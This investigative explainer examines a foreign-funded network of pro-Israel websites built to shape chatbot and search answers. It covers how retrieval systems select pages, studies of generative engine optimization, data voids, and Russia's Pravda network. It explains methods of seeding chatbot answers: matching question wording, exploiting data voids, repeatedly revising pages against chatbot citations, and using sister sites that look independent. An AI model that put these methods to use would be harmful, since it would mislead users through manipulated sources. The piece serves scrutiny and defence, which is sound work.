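On July 28, the day Drop Site published its investigation, Compassion Pulse published "Examining Claims of a Food Blockade in Gaza". The article distinguishes between a total blockade and "regulated humanitarian access", and between food that enters Gaza and food that reaches a family.

Its tone is balanced, and nearly every paragraph pairs Israel's explanation with a reply from critics, but the explanations are more detailed than the replies. In Israel's account, inspectors look for explosives, drone parts and military radios, and check seals and vehicle compartments. The critics are usually identified only as "humanitarian organizations and Palestinian sources", with no names, figures or examples.

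The article is also unbalanced in places. Its introduction refers to "the fact that Hamas steals and controls aid", but a later passage says such allegations "remain contentious and should not be treated as established facts". A chatbot might use either passage, and each would give its user a different impression.

The article lists the stages that aid passes through after it crosses the border, such as unloading, storage and transport, at least six times, each time to argue that hunger in Gaza doesn't prove that Israel is blocking food. The repetition is tedious to read from beginning to end, but it may suit web retrieval, because a system that takes only one or two paragraphs will probably get the main argument.

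Unlike the Fact Signal article, this one cites a real outside source, Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. It cites the institute for UN reporting that "famine is imminent" in northern Gaza. UN-backed monitors gave that warning in March 2024, and in August 2025 they confirmed a famine in and around Gaza City, which Israel disputed. The article's sections on borders and inspections also leave out the strongest example of the total blockade whose existence it questions: from March to May 2025, Israel stopped all supplies from entering Gaza for about eleven weeks.

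Most of the other links lead to sites in the network. Compassion Pulse links to Justorium's "examination" of the blockade, Fact Signal's "documentation" of stolen aid and Paxpoint's "overview" of humanitarian conditions. Fact Signal's article on permanent control links to a Paxpoint page as "a review of Israel's Gaza policy" and to a Cognitura page as legal analysis. One firm publishes all of these sites for one client, but the links could give readers the impression that several organizations had looked into the matter separately and agreed.

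The linked pages can also be much less restrained. Compassion Pulse calls its page on hunger "our related analysis of the starvation narrative", but the page's address contains a blunter title, in which Hamas's starvation narrative "once again collapses under the facts".

### Sources and labels

The three articles meet only some of the standards that Parscale's team drew from its tests. They have plenty of headings, and the two from July sound neutral. Their sourcing is much weaker, though some other pages do better. Fact Signal's March article on Iran and the Gulf states has numbered footnotes citing outside publications, including the Jerusalem Post and the Middle East Forum, an American think tank that supports Israel. Culturavia's article on American values links to Israel's parliament and the Times of Israel. Readers can check these sources, though most are Israeli or pro-Israel.

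The position of the FARA label varies in the filed copies. In the Allyvia article from February and the Fact Signal article from March, it is in small print at the bottom, after the menus and copyright notice. In the two July articles, it is near the top of the first page. Clock Tower X may have moved it, but Drop Site still described it as being at the bottom in July, so the pages may show it twice. In both positions, the label is outside the article's text.

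A reader who looks can find out who owns the sites. Culturavia's contact address uses Clock Tower X's domain. In March, Fact Signal's footer included the name "Friends for Peace", which the senders of the campaign's text messages also used. But someone reading only an article could easily miss these details.

### The killing of Hind Rajab

On January 29, 2024, five-year-old Hind Rajab was in a car in Gaza City with six relatives. She spent hours on the phone to the Palestinian Red Crescent, pleading for help. Rescuers found her body days later in a car full of bullet holes. The Israeli military denied that its troops had been in the area.

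Independent investigators soon found strong evidence against this denial. Forensic Architecture, a research agency at the University of London, studied the car with Earshot, an audio investigation group, and Al Jazeera journalists. They counted 335 bullet holes, Common Dreams reported in 2024, and concluded that an Israeli tank had probably fired from 13 to 23 metres away. At that distance, they wrote, it was "not plausible that the shooter could not have seen" that the car held civilians, including children. Novara Media's *Israel Finally Admits Responsibility for Killing Five-Year-Old Hind Rajab* reports that the Washington Post and Sky News also concluded that Israeli forces had fired on the car. Israeli soldiers then shelled the ambulance that went to rescue Hind and killed two medics.

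Clock Tower X published an article that Drop Site says "casts doubt on the killing", even though the main findings had been public for well over a year.

On August 19, 2026, three weeks after Drop Site's report, Israel admitted that its troops had killed Hind Rajab, according to Gulf Times' *Israel admits its troops killed 5-year-old Hind Rajab in Gaza* (2026). The military ordered a criminal investigation, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Israel army admits firing on car in Gaza death of five-year-old*. Any suggestion that Israeli troops weren't responsible is now false by Israel's own account, though the admission doesn't settle whether the soldiers knew who was in the car or committed a crime.

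The case also shows a risk of publishing for chatbots, which may still find a government's old articles online after the government changes its position.

### The journalists of Gaza

One of the network's articles, "The Reality Behind Gaza's 'Journalists'", claims that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organizations, according to Drop Site's report on the Quincy Institute's website.

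Israel has killed 259 media workers since October 7, 2023, including 210 Palestinian journalists in Gaza, according to Committee to Protect Journalists figures reported by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The Israeli military says some of the dead were fighters. The Algemeiner's *A Lesson for the Media* repeats several of its accusations. The military said Hamza al-Dahdouh, an Al Jazeera journalist it killed in January 2024, belonged to Palestinian Islamic Jihad's rocket unit, and that a cameraman who died with him was on a list of Hamas fighters. It also accused two living Al Jazeera correspondents of being Hamas commanders.

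Some individual accusations may be true, but a few cases are far from a majority. Even a majority of the 210 dead in Gaza would be at least 106 people, and the article's claim is about journalists in Gaza generally, including the living. HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog that argues the same case, claims only that a "substantial number" of the killed journalists were members of armed groups or affiliated with them.

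"Links" is also vague. It could mean that a person commanded a rocket unit or edited video for a Hamas-run television station. The laws of war treat these very differently. Journalists are civilians, and an army may attack them only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Members of an armed group who have a continuous combat role can also be targets, but a job at a Hamas-run station doesn't by itself make someone a target. So even if most of Gaza's journalists had some link to an armed group, this wouldn't show that Israel was entitled to kill them.

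The network also suggests that news from Gaza is staged. Allies for Peace asks in its most popular video whether the Gaza updates in people's feeds "weren't actually real". In *Gazawood*, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), another press freedom group, describes this kind of accusation as a smear campaign. The title is a label that accusers use to liken footage from Gaza to Hollywood films. Several influential pro-Israel social media accounts spread it, including one on X that is called "Gazawood" and has over 90,000 followers.

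The majority claim is therefore unsupported, though it is harder to disprove than a denial of responsibility for Hind Rajab's death. Israel's own investigations have done little to settle such questions. According to Naharnet's *Israel army launches criminal probe into killing of five-year-old Hind Rajab* (2026), the military's August 2026 statement covered reviews of 150 incidents but announced decisions on only five. The statement didn't mention the August 2025 hospital strikes that killed five journalists.

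### The genocide charge

The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, committed with intent to destroy the group "in whole or in part". Much of the dispute over Gaza is about intent. Few people deny that Israel has killed a very large number of civilians.

In September 2025 a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, and inferred genocidal intent from officials' statements and the way Israel conducted the war. The commission's members are independent experts, so their finding isn't a court judgment or the position of the UN as a whole. The International Court of Justice ordered Israel in January 2024 to prevent genocidal acts, but it didn't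 decide at that stage whether any had taken place.

Israel rejects the charge of genocide and says it is fighting Hamas in self-defence. The American Jewish Committee, an advocacy group, makes a similar case. AJC (2025) argues that Israel wants to destroy Hamas and goes to great lengths to protect civilians. It describes genocide as "the destruction" of a group, which omits intent and the words "in part", and so makes the charge sound harder to prove than it is in law.

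Compassion Pulse claims that new casualty figures debunk the charge. No casualty figure can settle the question alone, because the convention sets no minimum number of deaths and a court must also consider intent. Figures can still be relevant evidence. For example, if a large share of the dead were fighters, that would support Israel's account of its aims.

Israel's government and some scholars share the network's legal opinion that Israel hasn't committed genocide, but the UN commission and many other scholars have concluded that it has. Fact Signal presents the network's opinion as a fact-check. A chatbot that did the same would be misleading, because there is no settled finding.

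### Selective facts, and Parscale's reply

Much of the network's material is true but incomplete. Culturavia's article on American values, for example, argues that Israel is the Middle Eastern country closest to the United States because all its citizens can vote, its courts restrain the government and its newspapers criticize politicians. Arab citizens do vote, sit in parliament and serve on the Supreme Court. But about three million Palestinians live in the West Bank under Israeli military control and can't vote in Israeli elections because they aren't citizens. By discussing only citizens, the article leaves out the main objection to its argument, and an ordinary fact-check might find no error in its sentence about voting.

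Other articles are plainly opinion. They address questions that depend on predictions and values, such as whether rebuilding Gaza should wait until Hamas disarms or whether the alliance is worth its cost. A government may argue its side of these questions, but the sites present such opinions as research, education or fact-checking.

Parscale described the work to the Washington Examiner as "identifying and addressing demonstrably false claims by Iran", which he said careless news outlets had amplified. When the newspaper pointed out that many articles in this foreign-funded network complain about foreign influence, he replied that it was "not ironic to point out foreign disinformation while working to correct it".

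There were false claims to correct. AAP FactCheck, an Australian service, found that a commentator had shared a video of a 2023 rocket attack's aftermath as footage of cars burning in "Tel Aviv right now". It had previously debunked her claims about damage to a CIA headquarters in Dubai. A site that explained such errors and linked to the evidence would be useful regardless of who funded it.

But Parscale's description fits only part of the network. Allyvia's nuclear article makes an unsourced claim rather than correcting one. Fact Signal's article on permanent control answers an open political question, and Culturavia's praise of Israeli democracy has nothing to do with Iranian disinformation. The article on Hind Rajab questioned findings that Israel itself later largely accepted.

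## Why build websites that few people visit

Parscale says the sites correct false claims about Israel and Iran, but few people visit them to read the corrections. Most of the sites get "a few hundred unique visitors each month", according to a Drop Site report that the Quincy Institute also published.

### How reliable the visitor figures are

In its opening, Drop Site gives no source for that figure and doesn't say which months it covers. The figure is probably an estimate from a commercial traffic service, since only a site's owner can count visitors directly. These services track the browsing of a sample of internet users and scale up the results. Many also estimate traffic from a site's rank in search results and how often people search for the relevant words.

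Both methods work badly for small sites. Suppose a service watches one internet user in every 1,000, and a site has 300 real visitors a month. On average, the sample will include 0.3 of them. In about three months out of four it will include none, and the site will seem to have no visitors. In most of the other months it will include one, which gives a raw estimate of 1,000. Real services smooth their numbers and combine several kinds of data, but they still have very little data on a site this small. Estimates from search rankings also leave out people who arrive from an email or a text message, and Clock Tower X sends both.

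"Unique visitors" usually means unique browsers, so someone who opens Allyvia on a phone and a laptop may count twice. Some of the visitors in 2026 were presumably journalists.

Even if the sites' true traffic were five times the estimates, most of them would have only one or two thousand visitors a month, in a country with more than 250 million adults. The counts on the firm's video pages, which aren't estimates, are even lower. On a page from the video platform Rumble that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on August 3, several videos had four to eight views after five or six months.

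It is therefore fairly certain that few people read the sites, though the exact number is unclear. But traffic services try to count people, so a crawler that copies every page of Allyvia for a search index adds nothing to the total.

### The builders' account

According to Axios, the project began with Parscale's complaint that AI platforms drew mainly on anti-Israel information, which he thought was turning people against the country. Other supporters of Israel were warning at the time that it was losing the argument on social media. Axios cites a Pew survey in which 60 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53 percent a year earlier.

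Axios gives no evidence for Parscale's belief about the sources, and it would be hard to test because people disagree about what counts as anti-Israel. Some would call a UN report on hunger in Gaza anti-Israel, while others would consider it basic evidence. A chatbot that used only accurate reports could still give answers that Israel's government disliked. But the plan doesn't depend on whether the belief is fair. If chatbots repeat what they find on the web, a government can try to change their answers by adding pages, without permission from any AI company.

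Market Brew's job was to work out which pages chatbots would pick. Testing the sites on an imitation AI platform presumably involved loading pages into a small private index, asking questions and recording which passages the system selected. The team could then rewrite a passage and ask again. On ChatGPT, the team would have to wait for a crawler to revisit the page, and it couldn't tell whether a different result came from the new wording or from another change in the system.

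The team's finding that sourced, factual and tightly organized text did best may not hold for real chatbots, depending partly on what else was in the simulation's index. On the live web, an Allyvia article competes with Wikipedia, newspapers and government sites, so it could outrank a few weak pages in a simulation and never appear in ChatGPT. The test may also have been circular. The team designed the sites to match how AI platforms "think", and if it built the simulation on the same assumptions, the sites would do well in it. Parscale's firm has invested in Market Brew, which gives both companies a reason to report success.

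Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, makes a more modest claim about the work than the one in the contract. He told Axios that it is about "making sure your facts are eligible to be part of" the conversation. A web page is eligible if a crawler can reach it, a search index includes it and its text matches someone's question well enough to make it a candidate. NoonPost reports that Market Brew sells tools for analysing queries, strengthening the connections in meaning between pages and modelling a site's structure, all of which could help make a page eligible even if it has no readers.

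Stouffer also said that the work is "less about changing the conversation". This is harder to accept, because Axios described the project's aim as getting AI systems to portray Israel more favourably, and supplying the facts that chatbots use in their answers is one way to change those answers.

### One question, step by step

Drop Site asked Perplexity whether it was "beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation" with Israel, according to its report credited to the Quincy Institute. AI companies keep many details of their systems secret, but the general steps are known well enough to trace how a chatbot would handle this question.

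The system begins by rewriting the question as search queries. It might write "benefits of US-Israel military cooperation", which will mostly find supporters, or "US military aid to Israel pros and cons", which will also find critics. The wording can matter more than anything on the pages. A publisher can't control it, but can guess it and use it in titles and subheadings. Visitor numbers don't affect this step, because the system hasn't looked at any websites yet.

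The queries then go to an index. Some indexes list the pages that contain each word. Others store each passage as a long list of numbers, which a model calculates so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The system converts the query in the same way and looks for the passages with the closest numbers. Searching by meaning can match "enhance military cooperation" with an article about "deeper defence ties", even though the two phrases share no words.

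A page must already be in the search index to have any chance of being retrieved. Crawlers follow links, so they can easily copy a site whose articles link to one another. For example, an Allyvia article about Chinese parts for Iran's air defences, which Clock Tower X (2026) filed on June 2, links to an older Allyvia post about the anniversary of the 1979 takeover of the US embassy in Tehran. Human visits matter little at this step, although search engines tend to revisit popular pages more often.

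Next, the search engine ranks the matching pages, and the chatbot's system may then rank individual passages. An Allyvia article dated December 30, 2025, is a very good candidate because its opening paragraph answers the question in almost the same words. There, Clock Tower X (2025) cites an analysis that values the partnership's "annual benefits to the United States" at about $48 billion, compared with about $3.3 billion a year in American security assistance.

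Allyvia's February article on Central Command is entirely about military cooperation, but it is a weaker match. Its takeaways are mostly about what the arrangement does for Israel and the region. In one, Clock Tower X wrote that Israel keeps its freedom of action "while gaining strategic depth and deterrence". Someone asking what the United States gains would have to work out the answer from the rest of the article.

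Search engines also consider a site's reputation, which they judge largely by links from other sites. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a large conservative think tank in Washington, published a report in March 2025 that recommends moving to "an equal strategic partnership" with Israel over two decades. Allyvia is at a clear disadvantage because Heritage is much older and better known, and many more sites link to it. Allyvia's advantages are that its article is newer and answers the question in one sentence, while a long policy report may spread its answer over many pages. Being newer probably doesn't help much with this question, which people have asked for decades, but it would help a lot with a question about last week's fighting.

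Human behaviour matters most in ranking. Evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google showed that Google uses records of which search results people click. A page that people keep skipping can therefore fall in the rankings. For an unusual query, though, Google has few clicks to use and must rely more on the pages' text and links. Visits from text messages or emails don't involve clicking a search result, so they add nothing to these records.

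The system then selects a few passages to give the model. Clear structure helps, because a passage about "this arrangement" is useless if the arrangement was named three paragraphs earlier. Some systems try not to take everything from one website, so running nine sites instead of one could be an advantage. A system that treats Allyvia, Econora and Innovascope as unrelated publishers might choose passages from all three and count them as varied sources. Visitor numbers would matter only if the system used popularity as a sign of quality.

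Finally, the model writes its answer. In Drop Site's test, Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as the top source. If a model repeats the $48 billion figure, its user gets Allyvia's main point without opening Allyvia. The user may not learn that the article's opening credits the figure only to "a recent analysis". The $3.3 billion figure also leaves out the $500 million a year that the United States provides for missile defence and the emergency military aid it has provided since 2023. A user who clicks the link counts as a visitor, but only after the chatbot has used the page.

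### Readers who never visit

An article could reach far more people through chatbots than its traffic suggests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 people a month go directly to an Allyvia article. Suppose people also ask chatbots 100,000 questions a month to which the article is relevant, and the chatbots cite it in 2 percent of their answers. Those 2,000 answers would reach roughly 2,000 readers, or 40 times the direct audience. If one in 100 of those readers clicked the link, the article would gain only 20 visits, for a total of 70 that month.

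The advantage disappears if people ask only 1,000 relevant questions a month, because the same citation rate would then produce 20 answers that cite the article, fewer than its 50 direct readers. The number of answers that cite a page is the number of relevant questions multiplied by the citation rate, and outsiders don't know either figure for the Clock Tower network.

A chatbot citation is less valuable than a reader. Someone who opens the article may read its whole argument, while someone who reads the chatbot's answer may get one sentence from it, next to three sources that disagree.

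### Questions with few good pages

A search engine usually returns the best matches it has, even when none is good. In 2018 Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for searches that have few relevant results. In a data void, a new site with little reputation can rank high because it has little competition. Allyvia has almost no chance of outranking the world's newspapers for "Gaza war", but it might come first for a question that hardly anyone else has tried to answer.

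Breaking news creates voids of this kind. Shaw found that the network was publishing about the war on Iran within days of the first strikes. Newspapers were covering the strikes, but very few writers had yet discussed whether bombing Iran's Interior Ministry was good for human rights. An early article on that question would have had little competition. Such a void can close within weeks as reporters, researchers and critics publish their own work.

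Other voids come from the wording of a question. According to Axios, the network claims on Fact Signal that "Hamas's terrorist designation reflects global consensus". There is no such consensus, because the United States, Britain and other governments designate Hamas as a terrorist organization, but Russia, China, Turkey and the UN do not. Plenty of reliable pages list the governments that do, but a chatbot asked about a "global consensus" might have to work out the answer from several pages that never use the word "consensus". Fact Signal offers a ready-made but incorrect answer in the same words as the question.

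One-sided questions cause a similar problem even when a subject has plenty of coverage. Supporters of military cooperation write about its "benefits", while critics are more likely to write about the cost of aid, civilian deaths or American complicity. A search for the benefits will therefore find mostly supporters, and a chatbot that doesn't also search for criticism may give a one-sided answer. Heritage and many others have written about the subject of Drop Site's question, so it isn't a true data void, but the question's wording favours a site like Allyvia.

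In *Israel's Next Step* (January 2026), Clock Tower X's Allyvia argues that ending US military aid to Israel would strengthen the alliance. Relatively few other pages make this argument, because most people who want to end the aid object to Israel's conduct or to the expense, though Heritage's plan for an equal partnership rests on a similar idea.

The drawback of a data void is that few people may ask the question. In the invented example, a narrower question raises the share of answers that cite the page but is asked less often. A site could come first for hundreds of narrow questions and still reach very few people. This also makes reporters' tests hard to interpret, because a reporter who words a question much like one of the network's titles may be asking something that ordinary users never ask.

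The Hanover Institute, Israel's other project of this kind, took on questions with much more competition, such as whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza, which thousands of other pages address. Porath reports that it published 124 papers with more than 560,000 words in nine days, an average of about 4,500 words each. Hardly anyone could have read them that quickly. Data voids can't explain this strategy, which seems to depend on covering so many questions in so much detail that chatbots use some of the pages.

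### Other explanations for the low traffic

Drop Site treats the low traffic as a sign that the sites are meant for machines. Low traffic alone is weak evidence of this, because most new websites have few visitors. The sites might have failed to attract the human readers they were meant for, might exist mainly to fill a quota, or might be an ordinary attempt to rank high on Google.

Some features of the sites suggest that Clock Tower X wanted human readers. Allyvia's menu has sections called "American Voices" and "Get Involved", and Culturavia has a mission statement about helping students and communities experience Israel. A page meant only for a crawler wouldn't need these, although they could help a site look like a real organization. The Rumble videos also show that the firm can fail to attract people even with material plainly made for them.

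But the firm had an easy way to get more visitors. Its first contract required 50 million paid impressions a month. If one impression in 1,000 had led to a visit to the network, an ordinary rate for online advertising, the ads would have produced 50,000 visits a month, or about 5,000 for each of ten sites. Drop Site's figure for most of the sites is less than a tenth of that. Either Clock Tower X didn't buy the ads, or most of them didn't lead to the sites. If it did buy them, attracting readers was probably not a priority. The main exception is the text-message campaign, which sends people to the sites.

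A more plausible explanation is that the websites helped the firm meet its content quota. The first contract required at least 100 original pieces of content a month, and written pieces counted. The firm would have needed about 1,000 pieces between October 2025 and the end of July 2026, and hundreds of blog posts would have supplied a good part of that total. It also had the staff to write them. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reports that Parscale hired scores of subcontractors from Convergence Media, a communications firm.

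Still, blog posts are a strange way to meet the same contract's requirement that most of the content suit Gen Z. Truthout, a progressive American news site, quotes the clause, which names podcasts and "other relevant digital and broadcast outlets" as well as social media. Articles about Central Command or the Abraham Accords seem unlikely to appeal to many 20-year-olds. The agreement that Clock Tower X filed in June 2026 specifies monthly payments but no required number of articles or websites, and the firm continued to publish. An older quota could still have applied.

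Clock Tower X filed new batches of material with the Justice Department every second day for most of July, probably because of the law rather than a schedule of its own. FARA gives an agent 48 hours to file material after starting to distribute it, so a firm that publishes constantly has to file about every two days. Filings were much less regular earlier in the summer. The department's list shows one batch between May 19 and June 1, then ten on June 2 alone. A batch can contain one email or dozens of pages, so neither pattern is a good guide to how many articles the firm was producing.

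Ordinary Google search was one of the targets. The contract required monthly search engine optimization campaigns, and Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using the sites to influence search engines as well as chatbots. If the main goal was to get people to click on Google results, the sites seem to have mostly failed, judging by the visitor figures. The pages may rank too low, or rank high only for searches that few people make.

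However, search and chatbots are hard to separate as goals, because chatbots rely on search engines and Google now puts AI-written summaries above many of its results. Improving a page's ranking could help it appear as a search result, as a source in Google's summary and as a source in a chatbot's answer. A person who saw it in any of these places would count as a visitor only after clicking through to the page.

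The best evidence that chatbots were a main target is the contract's promise of "GPT framing results" and what Parscale and his team have said since. The low traffic is consistent with this but is only weak evidence for it. Even if Clock Tower X built the sites to fulfill its contract, chatbots could still have been a main target, because the contract required the firm to influence them.

The firm's own records could show which purpose came first:

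| Main purpose | What the records would probably show |
|---|---|
| Human readers | Advertisements that link to the sites, reports on how long people stayed, and changes to the sites when few people came |
| Filling a quota | Counts of finished articles, with little interest in what happened to them afterwards |
| Google search | Targets for rankings and clicks on particular searches |
| Chatbots | Lists of test questions, counts of citations, and new versions of articles that chatbots hadn't cited |

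Piro, the company behind the Hanover Institute, advertises a service that works as the last row describes. According to NoonPost, Piro publishes articles, measures how often AI systems cite them, and revises them based on the results. Evidence that Clock Tower X did the same on live chatbots, month after month, would be much stronger than its one reported test on a fake platform.

Server logs would be less decisive. A log records each request for a page, usually with the name of the program that made it, so Clock Tower X could compare how often OpenAI's crawlers and people's browsers visited Allyvia. But crawlers visit almost every public website, including those whose owners have never thought about chatbots.

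Outsiders can check some of this without the firm's help. Google and Meta keep public libraries of ads on their platforms. If Clock Tower X's ads there regularly lead to Allyvia or Fact Signal, that would strengthen the case that the sites were meant for human readers. Archived copies of the articles could also show whether the firm rewrote them, and whether the new versions were closer to the questions people ask chatbots.

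## What research shows about which pages chatbots cite

Parscale's team has not published the test behind its advice on writing for chatbots. Academic researchers have published dozens of experiments since 2023, and the later ones give less reason to think that rewriting a page will make chatbots cite it.

### The experiment behind the "40 percent" claim

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO*, along with a collection of 10,000 queries for testing the practice. They ran their main tests on 1,000 of these. For each query, they gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, the text of Google's top five results and had it write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and ran the query again.

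The study's main measure of visibility was a page's share of the words in the answer, with words near the beginning counting for more. Since five pages compete, an average page starts with about a fifth (19.3 percent). Adding quotations raised this to 27.2 percent, a relative gain of 41 percent and the source of the popular claim that GEO can raise visibility "by up to 40%". Adding statistics raised the share to 25.2 percent, and adding citations to 24.6 percent. Stuffing the page with words from the query, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7 percent.

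When the researchers added citations to all five pages, low-ranked pages gained visibility at the expense of high-ranked ones. The page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115 percent, while the first-ranked page lost 30 percent. This suggests that a little-known site could benefit from adding citations, but only if it reaches Google's top five.

Some of the rewrites were misleading. In one, the model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a sentence about robots and work, with no source for the figure. The page's visibility rose by 65.5 percent.

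Aggarwal and colleagues also reported gains of up to 37 percent on Perplexity. But according to Martinez (2026) in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, they uploaded the pages to Perplexity as files, so the test didn't measure whether it would find them on the web.

Martinez separates the steps with a simple formula:

chance of a citation = chance that the chatbot searches the web × chance that the search returns the page × chance that the chatbot cites a page it has received

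Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot searches the web for 40 percent of the questions on a subject, finds a page in 5 percent of those searches, and cites the page 30 percent of the times it finds it. The page is then cited in 0.6 percent of all answers. A rewrite that made the chatbot cite the page 40 percent more often after finding it would raise this to 0.84 percent. Getting the page into 10 percent of searches would raise it to 1.2 percent, even if the chatbot still cited the page only 30 percent of the times it found it.

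### What later experiments found

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites on about 1,900 queries, including questions about news and debates. It measured how early the model cited a page, rather than how many words the model wrote about it. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject gave a statistically significant improvement. All three involved retail products or video games, and no method worked for answering questions.

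On debate questions, adding statistics to a page made the model cite it 0.8 places later on average. Moving an unchanged page to the top of the list given to the model made the model cite it 1.5 places earlier. Part of the conflict with the 2023 results comes from the different measures, since a page can supply more of an answer's words without being cited first.

Puerto and colleagues also tried putting a summary for language models at the top of each page, like the "key takeaways" on Allyvia. The summaries helped with products and games but had no significant effect on news, debate or general questions. The gains also shrank as more competing pages used the same method. Israel's critics can hire GEO firms too, and Israel's own contractors may be competing with one another for a place in the same answers.

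In both experiments the researchers chose which pages the model received. Martinez describes a 2026 experiment, SAGEO Arena, in which a search system first had to find each page among 171,003 documents. Rewriting the main text of pages made them about 9 percent less likely to appear in the top 20 search results, and final citations fell by 6 percent. Apparently, a change that makes a page easier for a model to use can also make it harder to find.

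Good sourcing may also matter less than Parscale's team thinks. Martinez reports that in a 2024 experiment by Wan and colleagues, models strongly favoured text that addressed the question directly, often over text with scientific references or a neutral tone. If current chatbots behave the same way, Fact Signal's poor links may do little to reduce its chances of being cited.

The most recent experiment used current chatbots and real web pages. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, invented 80 brands. For each brand, they published an original product page and five rewrites, each made with a different method. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the six pages. The version rewritten with CORE, a method that keeps revising a text according to how models rank it, came first in 66 to 76 percent of the rankings, compared with about 17 percent expected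 by chance. The next best version was at least 56 percentage points behind, so most of the published methods did little or nothing.

CORE had advantages that a real publisher might lack. Kong and colleagues gave the chatbots the address of every page, so the experiment didn't test whether a search would find them. CORE's last rounds of revision also used rankings from ChatGPT itself. The results still suggest that someone who repeatedly tests pages on a real chatbot and revises them can have a large effect once the chatbot reads them. This may not work on every model, since Claude, which received the texts directly, usually ranked CORE's version last.

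Kong and colleagues also used an automatic checker to compare the numbers in the rewritten descriptions with the products' specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions to which a model had added statistics. Anyone who follows the standard advice to add figures, without having a person check them, is therefore likely to publish false ones.

### What ChatGPT's own searches show

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied the step that most experiments leave out. They collected 158,099 answers containing 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. They then sent the same questions to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini in a way that revealed the searches used for each answer.

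On average, ChatGPT's search returned 26 pages per question, and its answer cited three. Every cited page came from that search. ChatGPT cited 44 percent of the pages its search ranked first, but under 4 percent of those ranked 11th to 20th.

Chen and Koudas also compared pages within the same website to control for the site's reputation. How often ChatGPT's search returned a page and how high it ranked explained 32 percent of the variation in citations between these pages. The page features they measured, such as length, headings and age, together explained 2.8 percent.

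Pages did receive more citations when their titles or paragraphs closely matched the questions, typically about 15 percent more for a moderately better match. GEO consultants often recommend adding blocks of frequently asked questions. Pages with such a block had 18 percent more citations across all websites, but did no better than other pages on the same website. This is because popular sites are more likely to have the blocks, and chatbots cite popular sites more for other reasons.

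The study also suggests that climbing Google's rankings may not get a page into ChatGPT's search results. Of the pages that ChatGPT's search returned, 97 percent were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, and 99 percent were missing from Bing's top 30. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), a study of 1,000 consumer queries, likewise found little overlap between Google's top ten and the sites that four AI systems cited. Puerto and colleagues concluded that traditional SEO remains essential, but they showed only that a page's position in the list the model receives is important, and that list can be very different from Google's. Software like Market Brew's, which imitates ordinary search engines, may therefore be optimizing pages for the wrong ranking.

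ChatGPT also writes new search queries each time. When Chen and Koudas asked it the same question twice in one day, the two sets of queries overlapped by less than 3 percent and the cited pages by 15 percent. This may be why a title that closely matched the question helped with Gemini and Perplexity but had no measurable effect on ChatGPT, where a well-matched paragraph helped more.

These findings are correlations, drawn from questions about home internet and business software and from small, cheap versions of the models. Martinez, whose review ends in July 2026, found no study showing that any technique reliably makes a page easier for several chatbots to find over time.

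### Do chatbots cite little-visited sites more often?

Chatbots cite less popular sites slightly more often than Google's ordinary results do. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) ran 4,706 queries through Google and five AI search systems, and checked each cited site against a list of the million most popular sites. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) made a similar comparison with a different list. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 11,500 queries and looked instead at the 1,000 most popular sites.

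| Study | What it measured | Google's ordinary results | AI search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | Sites outside the top million | 11% | 14% to 19% |
| *The Rise of AI Search* | Sites outside the top million | 21.2% | 23.3% (Google's AI Overviews) |
| Grossman and colleagues | Sources from the top 1,000 sites | 37.8% | 36.5% (AI Overviews), 27.9% (Gemini) |

The gap is wider for the first result or source listed. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's first ordinary result came from a top-1,000 site for 53 percent of queries. The first source was such a site in 40 percent of AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's results, and in 33 percent of Gemini's answers.

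So a lack of visitors doesn't keep a site out of chatbots' answers. But these figures are little help in estimating any particular small site's chances of being cited, because many millions of websites fall outside the top million and share less than a quarter of the citations. These sites also include specialist journals, local newspapers and small companies with far more readers than Allyvia.

Kirsten and colleagues found that the pattern varied by subject. On questions about the Trump administration's executive orders, the two OpenAI systems they tested drew on sites that were significantly more popular. If the same is true of questions about Israel, a new site would be less likely to appear in ChatGPT than the overall averages suggest.

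Gemini may be an easier target. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 well-known publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, CNN and Reuters, that appeared in Google's results but never among Gemini's sources. All 21 had blocked the crawler setting that lets Google use their pages in Gemini's answers. They had good commercial reasons to block it, but a propaganda site has good reason to allow this use and then faces fewer strong competitors.

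### Russia's Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through websites is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 sites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

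In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, they debunked the claims in 48 percent and gave no real answer in the rest.

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much less alarming result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Five percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites.

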